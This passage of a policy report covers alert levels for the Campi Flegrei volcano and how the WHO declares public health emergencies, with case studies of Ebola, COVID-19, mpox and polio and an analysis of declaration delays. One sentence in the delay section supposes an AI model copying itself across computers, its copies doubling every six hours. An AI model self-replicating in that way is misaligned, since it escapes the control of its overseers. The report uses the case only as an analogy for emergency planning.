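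An orange alert would mean emptying hospitals, prisons and barracks. When raising the level triggers measures this expensive, officials have a strong reason not to raise it, and residents can no longer learn much from the level about changes in the volcano. In October 2025, 17 months after the expert commission had called for an update, the department split yellow and orange into two stages each. It also clarified that the alert could go straight to red from any level if the volcano changed suddenly. The extra stages should let scientists record a deterioration without triggering hospital evacuations. But a jump to red would skip the pre-alarm phase, when Italy plans to move the patients.

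More steps would still not have helped much with the earthquake that came next, because the colours track progress towards an eruption, and an earthquake can wreck houses without bringing an eruption any closer. The ground was rising by about 25 mm a month in autumn 2025, according to Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2025), but by only about 10 mm a month from February 2026. On 31 July, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook Naples and cut off power in places (Reuters, *Magnitude 4.7 quake strikes near Italy’s Naples, causing outages and damage*, 2026). It injured 26 people and drove hundreds from their homes, according to Marin's *Sute de persoane evacuate după un cutremur de suprafață la Napoli* (2026).

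The Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026) for the last week of November reported that the ground had risen about 34 cm since January 2025. Carbon dioxide emissions at one site remained high, but the scientists saw no sign of significant change in the short term.

Unrest has become a lasting part of life in Pozzuoli, and Italy has begun to deal with it through ordinary budgets and building policy. A decree published in November provides a billion euros over ten years, with housing grants and a commissioner in office until 2036 (Montagna, *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei*, 2026). In December the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, said that at least 4,000 to 5,000 people should move away from the Solfatara crater because of the earthquakes (Zazoom, *Terremoti ai Campi Flegrei Musumeci*, 2026). Evacuating the whole red zone would still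 require a red alert, and half a million people would then have three days to leave.

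## How the WHO decides that an event is an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which had 197 states as parties at the end of 2025, the Director-General of the WHO decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Regulations also set out who must inform the Director-General, how quickly, and who else has a say.

Governments agreed on the current Regulations in 2005, two years after SARS had spread from China to more than two dozen countries. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) explains that the previous version applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever. The current one covers any event that could spread illness across borders, including chemical accidents and deliberate releases. If somebody used an AI model to make and release a pathogen, these rules would already cover the outbreak.

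### When a government must report an event

Every government must keep an office, called a National Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour. Officials should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they do so with four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
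- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A serious and unusual outbreak must be reported even if it seems unlikely to leave the country. The question about travel and trade means that an event can also require notification partly because other governments might overreact to it.

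Governments skip the four questions for a few diseases and report even a single case. Rodier and colleagues list these as smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype. Amendments agreed in 2024 broadened the duty to report polio, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Under the amended text from the Council of the EU, governments must also apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 was first noticed.

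The WHO can also follow up reports from journalists, doctors or other countries. It must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. In practice the WHO has relied heavily on such reports. Hardiman wrote in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012) that focal points mainly supplied official information about events the WHO had already heard of from informal sources, such as the news.

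The four questions leave a lot to judgement. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten invented events to the focal points of 193 countries and asked which ones they would report. About three-quarters replied. The median agreement was 80% for the six events that most would have reported and 55% for the other four, close to the 50% minimum for a yes-or-no question. Haustein and colleagues also asked a panel of experts to judge the events. About 82% of focal points typically agreed when the panel thought an event needed reporting, but about half would have reported an event that the panel thought did not.

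That bias suits a duty to report, but the outbreaks in the test were invented, so reporting them could not reduce a country's tourism. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) covers focal points' real work, based on interviews with 29 of them and then a survey of all 193, of which 133 replied. Of the respondents, 95% said that Annex 2 was always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify the WHO, and 89% thought the 24-hour limit reasonable. Yet 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying the WHO, and those interviewed described the resulting delays as inevitable. Some respondents worried that contacting the WHO early would attract needless media attention (28%) or lead to needless restrictions on travel or trade (18%).

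These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because the officials were rating their own work and a third of countries did not answer. Among respondents, 95% had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 34% had data on bioterrorist attacks and 29% on radioactive spills. Half wanted the WHO to specify how many cases of each disease would meet a criterion.

### From a report to a declaration

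The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Officials usually treat this as three tests, none of which has a numerical threshold like the magnitude limits used by tsunami centres. Because the definition requires only a risk of international spread, the Director-General can declare an emergency before the disease has crossed a border.

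A Director-General who thinks that an event qualifies must consult the affected state. Article 12 then provides for two cases:

- If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what measures to recommend.
- If the two sides have not agreed after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether the event is an emergency. The state can put its case to the committee, but it cannot have the meeting postponed in order to do so.

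In both cases the Director-General makes the final decision, so a government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. In April 2009 the WHO held the first committee meeting, by teleconference, within 48 hours of deciding to call it. At that speed, an objection need not delay a declaration by much more than four days.

The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be a nominee of the affected state. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, the state's information, the answers to the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic.

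The Regulations allow the Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee if the affected state agrees. According to WHO (2026), a Director-General first did this in May 2026, when Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General consulted the two countries' health ministers before the declaration, and the committee gave its advice within days (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

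After declaring an emergency, the WHO issues "temporary recommendations", such as screening travellers or vaccinating people at risk. These are not binding, and governments may go further. A government whose extra measures hold up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, but the WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

### The declarations so far

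Between 2009 and May 2026, Directors-General declared nine PHEICs. Three other committees, all before COVID-19, met without a declaration following.

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still under review in May 2026 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
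| Ebola, eastern DR Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force on 22 May 2026 |
| MERS | Not declared (ten meetings, 2013–15) | – |
| Yellow fever, Angola and DR Congo | Not declared (two meetings, 2016) | – |
| Ebola, Équateur province, DR Congo | Not declared (one meeting, 2018) | – |

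Two teams have checked whether the committees' published reasons match the definition. Mullen et al. (2020) read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, from H1N1 to the first weeks of COVID-19, and noted which of the three tests each statement relied on. They found that committees often failed to explain which tests an event had met. Hemmat et al. (2025) extended the work to 101 statements from ten committees, issued up to November 2023, and reached much the same conclusion.

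Emergency committees have applied the criteria inconsistently. Hemmat et al. point out that the H1N1 committee did not use the word "extraordinary" when it advised that the outbreak was an emergency, but later justified ending the emergency by saying that H1N1 was no longer extraordinary. For MERS, a respiratory disease that spread mainly in hospitals, the committee gave the lack of established transmission between people as one reason not to declare an emergency. The COVID-19 committee at first did not advise declaring one, even though it knew that people were infecting one another.

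Committees have also used reasons that are not in the definition. One was that a declaration would draw the world's attention. Another was that formal recommendations would not improve the response. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo at first thought this, although it accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread abroad. Whether a declaration would help is a sensible question, and it is close to the one behind the cost-loss rule, which depends on how much of the loss a declaration would avert. But because the definition does not mention it, governments have never agreed how much weight it should carry, so one committee can treat it as decisive and the next can ignore it.

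Some of the inconsistency may come from the method. Hemmat et al. used only public statements, which one author coded by hand, and a short statement can leave out much of a long discussion. The first H1N1 statement was 217 words long. Statements averaged about 1,020 words before COVID-19 and about 2,990 afterwards, and they now describe disagreements among members. Even so, the COVID-19 committee did not refer to all three tests until May 2023, when it advised ending the emergency.

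### Mpox in 2022: a divided committee

Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, had circulated for decades in central and west Africa. In May 2022 doctors in Europe and the Americas began to find it in people who had not travelled there, most of them men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee met on 23 June and advised against a declaration. Hemmat et al. report that members noted that few patients were severely ill, although the virus was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak.

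When the committee met again on 21 July, the WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in about 75 countries, and five deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured it, compared with eleven and three in June. Opponents said that the illness was mostly mild and largely confined to one group of people, and that a declaration could add to the stigma that group faced or set off a rush for scarce vaccine among people at little risk. Supporters replied that cases were still rising, the true number was probably higher, and the virus was spreading in ways doctors did not yet understand.

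On 23 July the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC anyway. He said the outbreak had spread rapidly around the world through new modes of transmission and met the criteria in the Regulations. Hemmat et al. describe this as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. "Overruled" is slightly too strong, since the committee had reached no consensus, but most of its members disagreed with him.

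Going only by the definition of a PHEIC, the six supporters had the better case. The definition does not require severe illness, and the virus was clearly spreading between countries. The opponents' best arguments were about whether a declaration would do more good than harm, which is not part of the three tests. At a later meeting, some members complained that the criteria were inadequate for the decision.

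Cases peaked within weeks of the declaration, but this does not show that it worked, because many gay men had already changed their behaviour and some countries had begun vaccinating. The episode shows how much it matters who decides. If the Regulations had required a majority or a consensus of the experts, the WHO would not have declared an emergency in July 2022.

### The pandemic emergency

In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the PHEIC, which allows only yes or no. Governments responded in the 2024 amendments by creating a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The Dutch government's copy of the amended articles, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, gives the definition in English. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets all four of these conditions:

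- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

After finding that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the Director-General follows the same procedure to decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The 2026 Ebola outbreak was an early test. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Director-General found that the outbreak did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

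Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed advice from the WHO. They added a level above the PHEIC, where the danger is already obvious, but no lower levels like those on the volcano scales. A committee with limited early evidence of a new disease still has to choose between a PHEIC and no alert.

Hemmat et al. welcome the new term because the public will understand it more easily than "PHEIC". But they warn that the test of wide geographical spread overlaps with the existing test of international spread, and that the old inconsistencies will get worse unless the WHO explains how it interprets the two.

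The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven states had formally rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their constitutions require parliament to approve new obligations first, and most of them promised to withdraw the rejection afterwards. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have rejected the amendments for political reasons, mainly concern about national sovereignty. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, a state that still rejects the amendments has no legal duty to recognise the new level, though the underlying PHEIC still applies to it.

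### How an emergency ends

The Director-General ends a PHEIC when the event no longer meets the definition, after consulting the affected states and the committee. An affected state can also propose ending it. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so in practice the committee meets about every three months.

These reviews require somebody to argue regularly for keeping each emergency in place, but they do not make that argument hard to win. In early 2023 the COVID-19 committee advised keeping the emergency partly to maintain global attention. In May it advised ending it because deaths and hospital admissions had fallen and the disease was no longer unusual or unexpected, although COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a month. An event can stop being an emergency partly because people have grown used to it, so whether it is "extraordinary"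 is a poor guide to how much danger remains.

When a danger continues after an emergency ends, the WHO can issue "standing recommendations", which are also non-binding but suit routine, long-term use. It did so for both COVID-19 and mpox in August 2023. Standing recommendations let the WHO end an emergency without implying that the danger has gone.

### Polio, an emergency since 2014

The seven emergencies that the WHO has ended lasted between nine months and a little over three years, but polio has been an emergency for more than twelve years. The Director-General declared it in May 2014, when travellers were carrying wild poliovirus out of Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon. The WHO's statement on the committee's 45th meeting, on 14 May 2026, lists updates from Afghanistan, Malawi, Nigeria, Pakistan, Somalia and Togo. The aim was to stop the spread of wild virus during 2026 and, by 2028, to stop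 outbreaks of type 2 viruses descended from the weakened strain in oral vaccine.

Critics of the long polio emergency can cite the text of the Regulations. An event that has lasted twelve years is hard to call extraordinary, and the COVID-19 committee advised ending the emergency for a far deadlier disease on the ground that it was no longer unusual. The Regulations also forbid temporary recommendations to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which for polio was in May 2015. Hardiman found that limit "just barely compatible" with the H1N1 emergency, which lasted under 16 months. The polio emergency seems to fit the limit only if each three-monthly review counts as a new declaration, and that leaves the limit with no effect.

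The practical worry is that the label loses its meaning. A minister who hears that the WHO has declared a PHEIC cannot tell from the term alone whether to expect a new pandemic or an old campaign that is continuing. Critics can also point out that standing recommendations exist for this kind of long-lasting risk.

Supporters of keeping the emergency reply that polio still meets the criteria. The virus continues to cross borders, and one infected traveller can start an outbreak in a country that has been free of polio for decades. A quiet year is also a bad reason to end the emergency, because cases can rise again. The world recorded 359 cases of wild polio in 2014 and six in 2021, but 99 in 2024. The WHO also uses the emergency to recommend that countries where the virus is spreading vaccinate people before they travel abroad. Ending it just before eradication could suggest to governments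 and donors that the work was finished. The committee has acknowledged concerns about the length of the emergency and the case for exploring other measures, but has repeatedly concluded that the risk of international spread justifies keeping it.

There is little evidence that the polio emergency has made governments take other declarations less seriously, and nobody seems to have measured whether it has. Many governments did little after the COVID-19 declaration in January 2020, but they had other possible reasons, including doubt about how far the virus would spread. The polio emergency also imposes only a small burden, since its recommendations affect few people outside the countries concerned. The stronger objection is that the Regulations set an end date for the recommendations but none for the emergency itself, and that the WHO has been able to extend even the recommendations for more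 than a decade.

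## Late declarations: where the time goes

The WHO is more often criticized for declaring emergencies too late than for keeping them going too long, as critics think it has done with polio. Delays can occur at three points, and each needs a different remedy.

- Between onset and detection, people are already falling ill, but no laboratory or health ministry has recognised the outbreak.
- Between detection and declaration, officials know what the disease is, but the Director-General has not declared an emergency.
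- Between declaration and action, the emergency is official, but money, staff and supplies have not arrived in strength.

| Outbreak | Onset to detection | Detection to declaration | Declaration to large-scale action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | 86 days | 139 days | About 6 weeks |
| Ebola, eastern Congo, 2018–19 | 92 days | 351 days | Vaccination began 11 months before the declaration |
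| COVID-19, 2020 | 3 to 4 weeks | 30 days | About 6 weeks in many countries |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda, 2026 | At least 20 days | 3 days | First pledges within days |

*Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) gives the onset figures for the two earlier Ebola outbreaks, and *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) gives the one for 2026. Investigators work out afterwards who fell ill first, so this column is the least certain. The 20-day figure for 2026 is probably too low. According to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the first case at around 1 April, which would make the delay about 43 days.

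Long delays are normal in poor and war-torn countries. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* gives a median of 29 days from onset to detection. The median time from detection was 30 days to a declaration and 55 days to the start of vaccination, though both figures are based on very few outbreaks.

### West Africa, 2014: four and a half months to decide

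| Date | What happened | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2013 | The suspected first patient falls ill in Guinea | – |
| 22–23 March 2014 | Guinea identifies Ebola and notifies the WHO | 49 |
| 10 June | An internal WHO memo advises against a declaration | Under 500 |
| 24 July | The WHO gives the outbreak its highest internal grade | About 1,200 |
| 8 August | The Director-General declares a PHEIC | About 1,700 |
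| 16 September | The United States announces its main commitment | About 5,000 |

No one had ever found this species of Ebola in West Africa, so doctors looked for other diseases first. They suspected cholera, and tests confirmed it in seven patients who probably also had Ebola. According to Matson and colleagues, the WHO still presumed on 18 March that other patients had Lassa fever.

The 139 days that followed are harder to excuse. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak already met the legal criteria in March, which seems right, since the virus had reached Liberia by the end of that month. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails and memos showing that senior WHO officials were discussing a declaration in early June 2014. A memo of 10 June warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee, "could be seen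 as a hostile act" by the affected countries. Eleven days later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said publicly that the epidemic was out of control.

Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, used internal WHO documents and interviews to argue for a less political explanation for the delay. By 2014, he writes, specialists had come to think of Ebola as a neglected tropical disease instead of a threat to the world. Earlier outbreaks supported that view. Siedner, Gostin and colleagues (2015), in *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, note that health workers had controlled every one within 18 weeks, and that none had killed as many as 300 people. The WHO waited almost 20 weeks to declare the 2014 outbreak an emergency.

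Two independent panels blamed the WHO for the delay in 2015. The WHO commissioned the first, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam. It found significant and unjustifiable delays in the declaration and asked for an intermediate level of alert. Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine convened the other, which wanted a standing emergency committee that would publish its votes.

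The United States promised $750 million and 3,000 military personnel about six weeks after the declaration. Siedner and colleagues say that cases rose from about 1,100 to over 6,500 in the meantime, but their starting figure seems to leave out probable and suspected cases. With those included, the number roughly tripled. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states also imposed travel restrictions that it had not recommended.

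A declaration in June could have mattered a lot if the same help had followed it. American troops built 11 treatment units in Liberia, but nine never admitted an Ebola patient because the epidemic there was receding by the time they opened. Had they opened two months earlier, the beds would have been available near the peak. It is doubtful, though, that donors would have paid for them in June. By September, American aid workers had caught Ebola and cases were rising fast, and both probably influenced the US government more than the WHO's announcement did.

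Siedner and colleagues list the risks of declaring too early, such as border closures, misspent health funds and damage to fragile governments. They still conclude that a mistaken early declaration would do less harm than a late one, and they would accept declarations for outbreaks that never become large. They also want several grades of PHEIC, since the WHO already graded emergencies internally and used its highest grade two weeks before the public declaration.

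### Eastern Congo, 2018–19: three refusals

| Committee meeting | Cases | Advice | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | About 220 | No | The response was fast, and the virus had not crossed a border |
| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | No | Still no spread abroad, and no added benefit from declaring |
| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 | No | An emergency for Congo and the region, but not for the world |
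| 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 | Yes | A case in the city of Goma, renewed spread and a lack of money |

Congo identified this outbreak on 31 July 2018, a week after declaring a smaller one over. Detection took 92 days even though the country knew the disease well, perhaps because the outbreak was more than 600 km east of any earlier one caused by the same virus.

The refusal in June 2019 is the hardest to defend. Three infected people had just crossed into Uganda, so the outbreak had spread internationally, and the committee accepted that it was extraordinary. Its acting chair, the Norwegian epidemiologist Preben Aavitsland, explained that Congo had nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the committee thought a declaration would avert almost none of the loss and cost a good deal.

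It was partly right. Health workers had started vaccinating within a week of detection, and Matson and colleagues think the campaign was a major reason this epidemic grew much more slowly than West Africa's. Armed attacks and distrust of health workers were the biggest remaining obstacles, and a declaration could do little about either. It could do more to raise money. The World Bank announced up to $300 million a week after the declaration, although it had been preparing the package beforehand. The feared restrictions were mild. Rwanda closed its crossing at Goma on 1 August but reopened it within hours.

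The outbreak ended in June 2020 with about 3,470 cases. The late declaration may have delayed the money, but that was a smaller loss than West Africa suffered from a delay less than half as long. The time between detection and declaration is therefore a poor measure of the damage, which also depends on what responders do in the meantime.

### COVID-19: a lost week and a lost month

| Date | What happened | Confirmed cases worldwide |
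|---|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan | – |
| 31 December | China's first official report | 27 (suspected) |
| 22–23 January 2020 | The committee meets and divides | About 580 |
| 30 January | The committee agrees, and the Director-General declares a PHEIC | About 7,800 |
| 11 March | The Director-General calls the outbreak a pandemic | Over 118,000 |

The WHO's COVID-19 Emergency Committee split roughly in half in January 2020. Members who wanted to wait pointed to the small number of cases abroad and the measures China was taking, and the committee offered to meet again within about ten days. Jee, one of its 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that the WHO did not declare an emergency at that point because a declaration "requires a consensus of committee members". The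 Regulations do not require consensus, and the WHO declared mpox an emergency without it in 2022. If other members shared Jee's belief, any sizeable minority could have delayed the COVID-19 declaration, even though nobody had decided to give it that power.

By 30 January, the virus had spread from person to person outside China, and five of the WHO's six regions had confirmed cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the Director-General could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It was much harsher about February 2020, calling it a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen while the virus spread.

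That finding suggests an earlier declaration would have had limited effect. Most governments did so little in the six weeks or so they had that they would probably have done little with a seventh. An analysis of the 2009 influenza pandemic, *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, reaches a similar conclusion about another missed week. Faster testing in California might have brought global alerts forward to 18 April, but by then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States, and containment was unlikely.

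Governments were quick to restrict international traffic. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported significant restrictions to the WHO, though the committee had not recommended any. A few also used the time to prepare. South Korea built up mass testing in February, which Jee credits for its strong response. Many other governments imposed drastic measures only in the second half of March. The overcrowded hospitals of northern Italy probably changed their minds more than the word "pandemic", which had no legal force at the time.

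### Ebola in 2026: three days to decide

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | A health worker falls ill in Bunia, in Congo's Ituri province |
| 30 April | Field tests in Bunia find no Ebola |
| 5 May | The WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining town where four health workers had died within four days |
| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds an ebolavirus in 8 of 13 samples |
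| 15 May | Congo declares an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, and Uganda confirms an imported case |
| 17 May | The Director-General declares a PHEIC |
| 18 May | Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declares a continental emergency |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets and agrees with the declaration |

The dates of the first tests and deaths come from Magome (2026), in *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*. Nearly all of the lost time came before 14 May. The standard rapid test in the provincial laboratory looks for the commonest Ebola species and cannot detect Bundibugyo, a rarer one. WHO (2026) reports that 20 early samples tested negative for this reason. Staff then had to send samples across the country to Kinshasa. (The same notice describes a detection gap of four weeks, but the dates it gives are 19 days apart.)

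A negative test should have been less reassuring than it was. The columnist Mukesh Kapila points out in *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026) that malaria and typhoid kill patients but seldom the staff who treat them, so a cluster of dead health workers is a classic sign of a haemorrhagic fever. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four other suspicious illnesses or clusters in the region in March and April. In each, investigators reported negative tests or no result, and nobody publicly established a cause. The paper does not claim that these belonged to the outbreak. Tests of AI models have the same limitation, because a test for one dangerous ability does not measure others that its designers did not think of.

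The Director-General, Tedros, then moved faster than any of his predecessors had for Ebola. He declared the emergency without waiting for a committee, "in view of the need for urgent action", as he told reporters. The committee met two days later, so skipping it saved about two days. The bigger change was in how much evidence he required. He did not wait for a long list of confirmed cases, and WHO published his reasons:

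- Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.
- Two people with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours.
- At least four health workers had died, which suggested that the virus was spreading in clinics.
- Eight of the first 13 samples were positive. With the other signs, this pointed to "a potentially much larger outbreak than what is currently being detected".
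- Doctors had no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus.

Eight of the 13 samples tested positive, or 62%. A laboratory that tests widely finds mostly negatives, so officials were probably testing only a small part of the outbreak. If the same share of the 246 suspected cases were real, there would have been about 150 cases, compared with the eight confirmed. With only 13 samples, the statistical range for that estimate runs from about 80 to 210. The doctors may also have sampled their most obvious patients. According to Akem and Oben, all 13 samples came from a single health zone, whereas the declaration describes "various areas".

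The unconnected cases in Kampala were stronger evidence, because it takes many infections at home before two travellers independently carry a disease abroad. Later estimates supported the Director-General. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, estimated the number of cases from deaths and, separately, from infected travellers. The two methods suggested between about 280 and 2,520 cases by 27 May, when laboratories had confirmed 125.

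### What governments did after 17 May

In its declaration, the WHO told governments that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, since closures push travellers onto unmonitored routes. Within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although South Sudan had no confirmed case, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026). Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. The United States also planned a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base, until a Kenyan court suspended the plan. The declaration did not prevent these restrictions, but it may not have caused them either, since the governments might have done the same after Congo's own announcement on 15 May.

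Donors responded quickly at first. The United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation promised money, but Africa CDC said on 28 May that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week. The European Union gave €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies.

Earlier, the United States had cancelled about 80% of the global health awards of its aid agency, USAID, and thousands of community health workers who used to report unusual illnesses had lost their jobs. Völkerrechtsblog blames these losses for Washington's late discovery of the outbreak. They probably slowed detection, but better-staffed clinics would still have had a test that could not find the virus. Kapila looked for data that would separate the effects of war, aid cuts and WHO failures, and concluded that nobody could separate them using public data.

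| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | New cases per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | – |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 31 |
| 15 August | 4,945 | 2,325 | 76 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 79 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

The June and August figures come from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* and *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*. The September and 2 December figures come from two WHO notices, both titled *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*. The epidemic is now the second-largest of any Ebola disease on record, after West Africa's.

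The daily average has been falling slowly since September, but the outbreak is still far from controlled. WHO (2026) called insecurity the greatest obstacle in November. It reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks had happened outside treatment centres. Patients outside these centres are more likely to infect their families. Health workers were following up 79 to 84% of contacts in the weeks before 2 December, against a target of 95%. The Director-General extended the emergency on 18 November.

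Uganda and Congo were covered by the same declaration, so its date cannot explain why their results were so different. Uganda recorded 20 cases and two deaths, and by August WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported no new cases there since 16 July. At the end of May, Uganda's health workers were following about 48 contacts for each confirmed case, while Congo had listed about 21. Uganda also had an easier task, with a handful of imported cases and no war in the affected area.

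### Estimating the cost of a delay

Nobody can rerun an epidemic with an earlier declaration, but the growth rate puts a rough limit on what one could have achieved. McCabe and colleagues assumed that cases in 2026 doubled every 7 to 14 days. At the middle value of 10 days, a delay of t days multiplies the outbreak by

2^(t/10)

Declaring the PHEIC on the day of detection, three days earlier, would have made the outbreak about a fifth smaller at the time of the declaration. Identifying the virus on 5 May, when the alert reached the WHO, would have saved nine days and left the outbreak at a little over half its actual size. Both figures are upper limits on the immediate gain, because they assume that an effective response starts on the day of the declaration. The eventual gain could be greater, because a smaller outbreak is easier to control.

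The same formula gives very different results for dangers that grow faster. If an AI model were copying itself and the number of copies doubled every six hours, three days would allow 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times as many copies, unless the model ran out of computers first. A decision that was quick for Ebola would be far too slow in that case.

Matson and colleagues compared 17 Ebola outbreaks and found that those detected later tended to be larger and last longer. Much of that pattern seems to come from the outbreaks in West Africa and eastern Congo. Among three smaller Congolese outbreaks between 2014 and 2018, the one that took longest to detect (45 days) had the fewest cases (eight). Remoteness, war and weak clinics can also both slow detection and help the disease spread, so faster detection alone would achieve less than the correlation suggests.

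Some outbreaks ended without any PHEIC, including one in Uganda in 2022 that took the country about six weeks to detect. According to *The geography of waiting*, 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. Uganda brought the outbreak under control after 164 confirmed and probable cases. Outbreaks like this are reason to doubt that a declaration is the main thing that brings an outbreak under control, although the WHO is also less likely to declare an emergency when a government is coping.

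Helen Clark, who co-chaired the COVID-19 panel, says that by the time anyone declares a health emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). She wants governments to fund local clinics and communities that can report unusual illness. The mpox outbreak supports her view. The WHO declared an emergency in 2022, and rich countries vaccinated their own people, but no vaccine reached Congo, where the virus was spreading most. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report on mpox, says that warning signs were plain there from 2023 and that almost nobody responded until the second declaration in August 2024. She says that declaration did release resources, though, which is a good reason to keep the power to declare emergencies.

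Money agreed beforehand can shorten the last of the three delays. A WHO committee proposed a $100 million emergency fund in 2011, but governments had still not funded it when Ebola struck in 2014. The WHO set up its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015. In 2026 it released $3.9 million from the fund within three days of the declaration, though this was less than 1% of what donors initially pledged. No comparable international fund exists for AI emergencies, so donors would still have to make their pledges after one was declared.

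## Political pressure on the body that declares

Internal emails showed that WHO officials delayed declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014 partly because they feared offending the affected countries. Governments can exert this kind of pressure without making threats, because officials know that governments control access to the evidence, fund the declaring body and choose its head. Other people push for a declaration because they would gain from it.

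| Source of pressure | Case | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The affected state controls the evidence | Chernobyl, 1986; famine in Sudan, 2024 | Against declaring |
| Countries fear losing trade and travel | Omicron, 2021 | Against declaring |
| A funder objects | Famine alert for northern Gaza, 2024 | Against declaring |
| Companies or agencies would gain | H1N1 influenza, 2009 (alleged); mpox, 2025 | Towards declaring |
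| Courts may punish the experts | L'Aquila earthquake, 2009 | Either way |

### States that control the evidence

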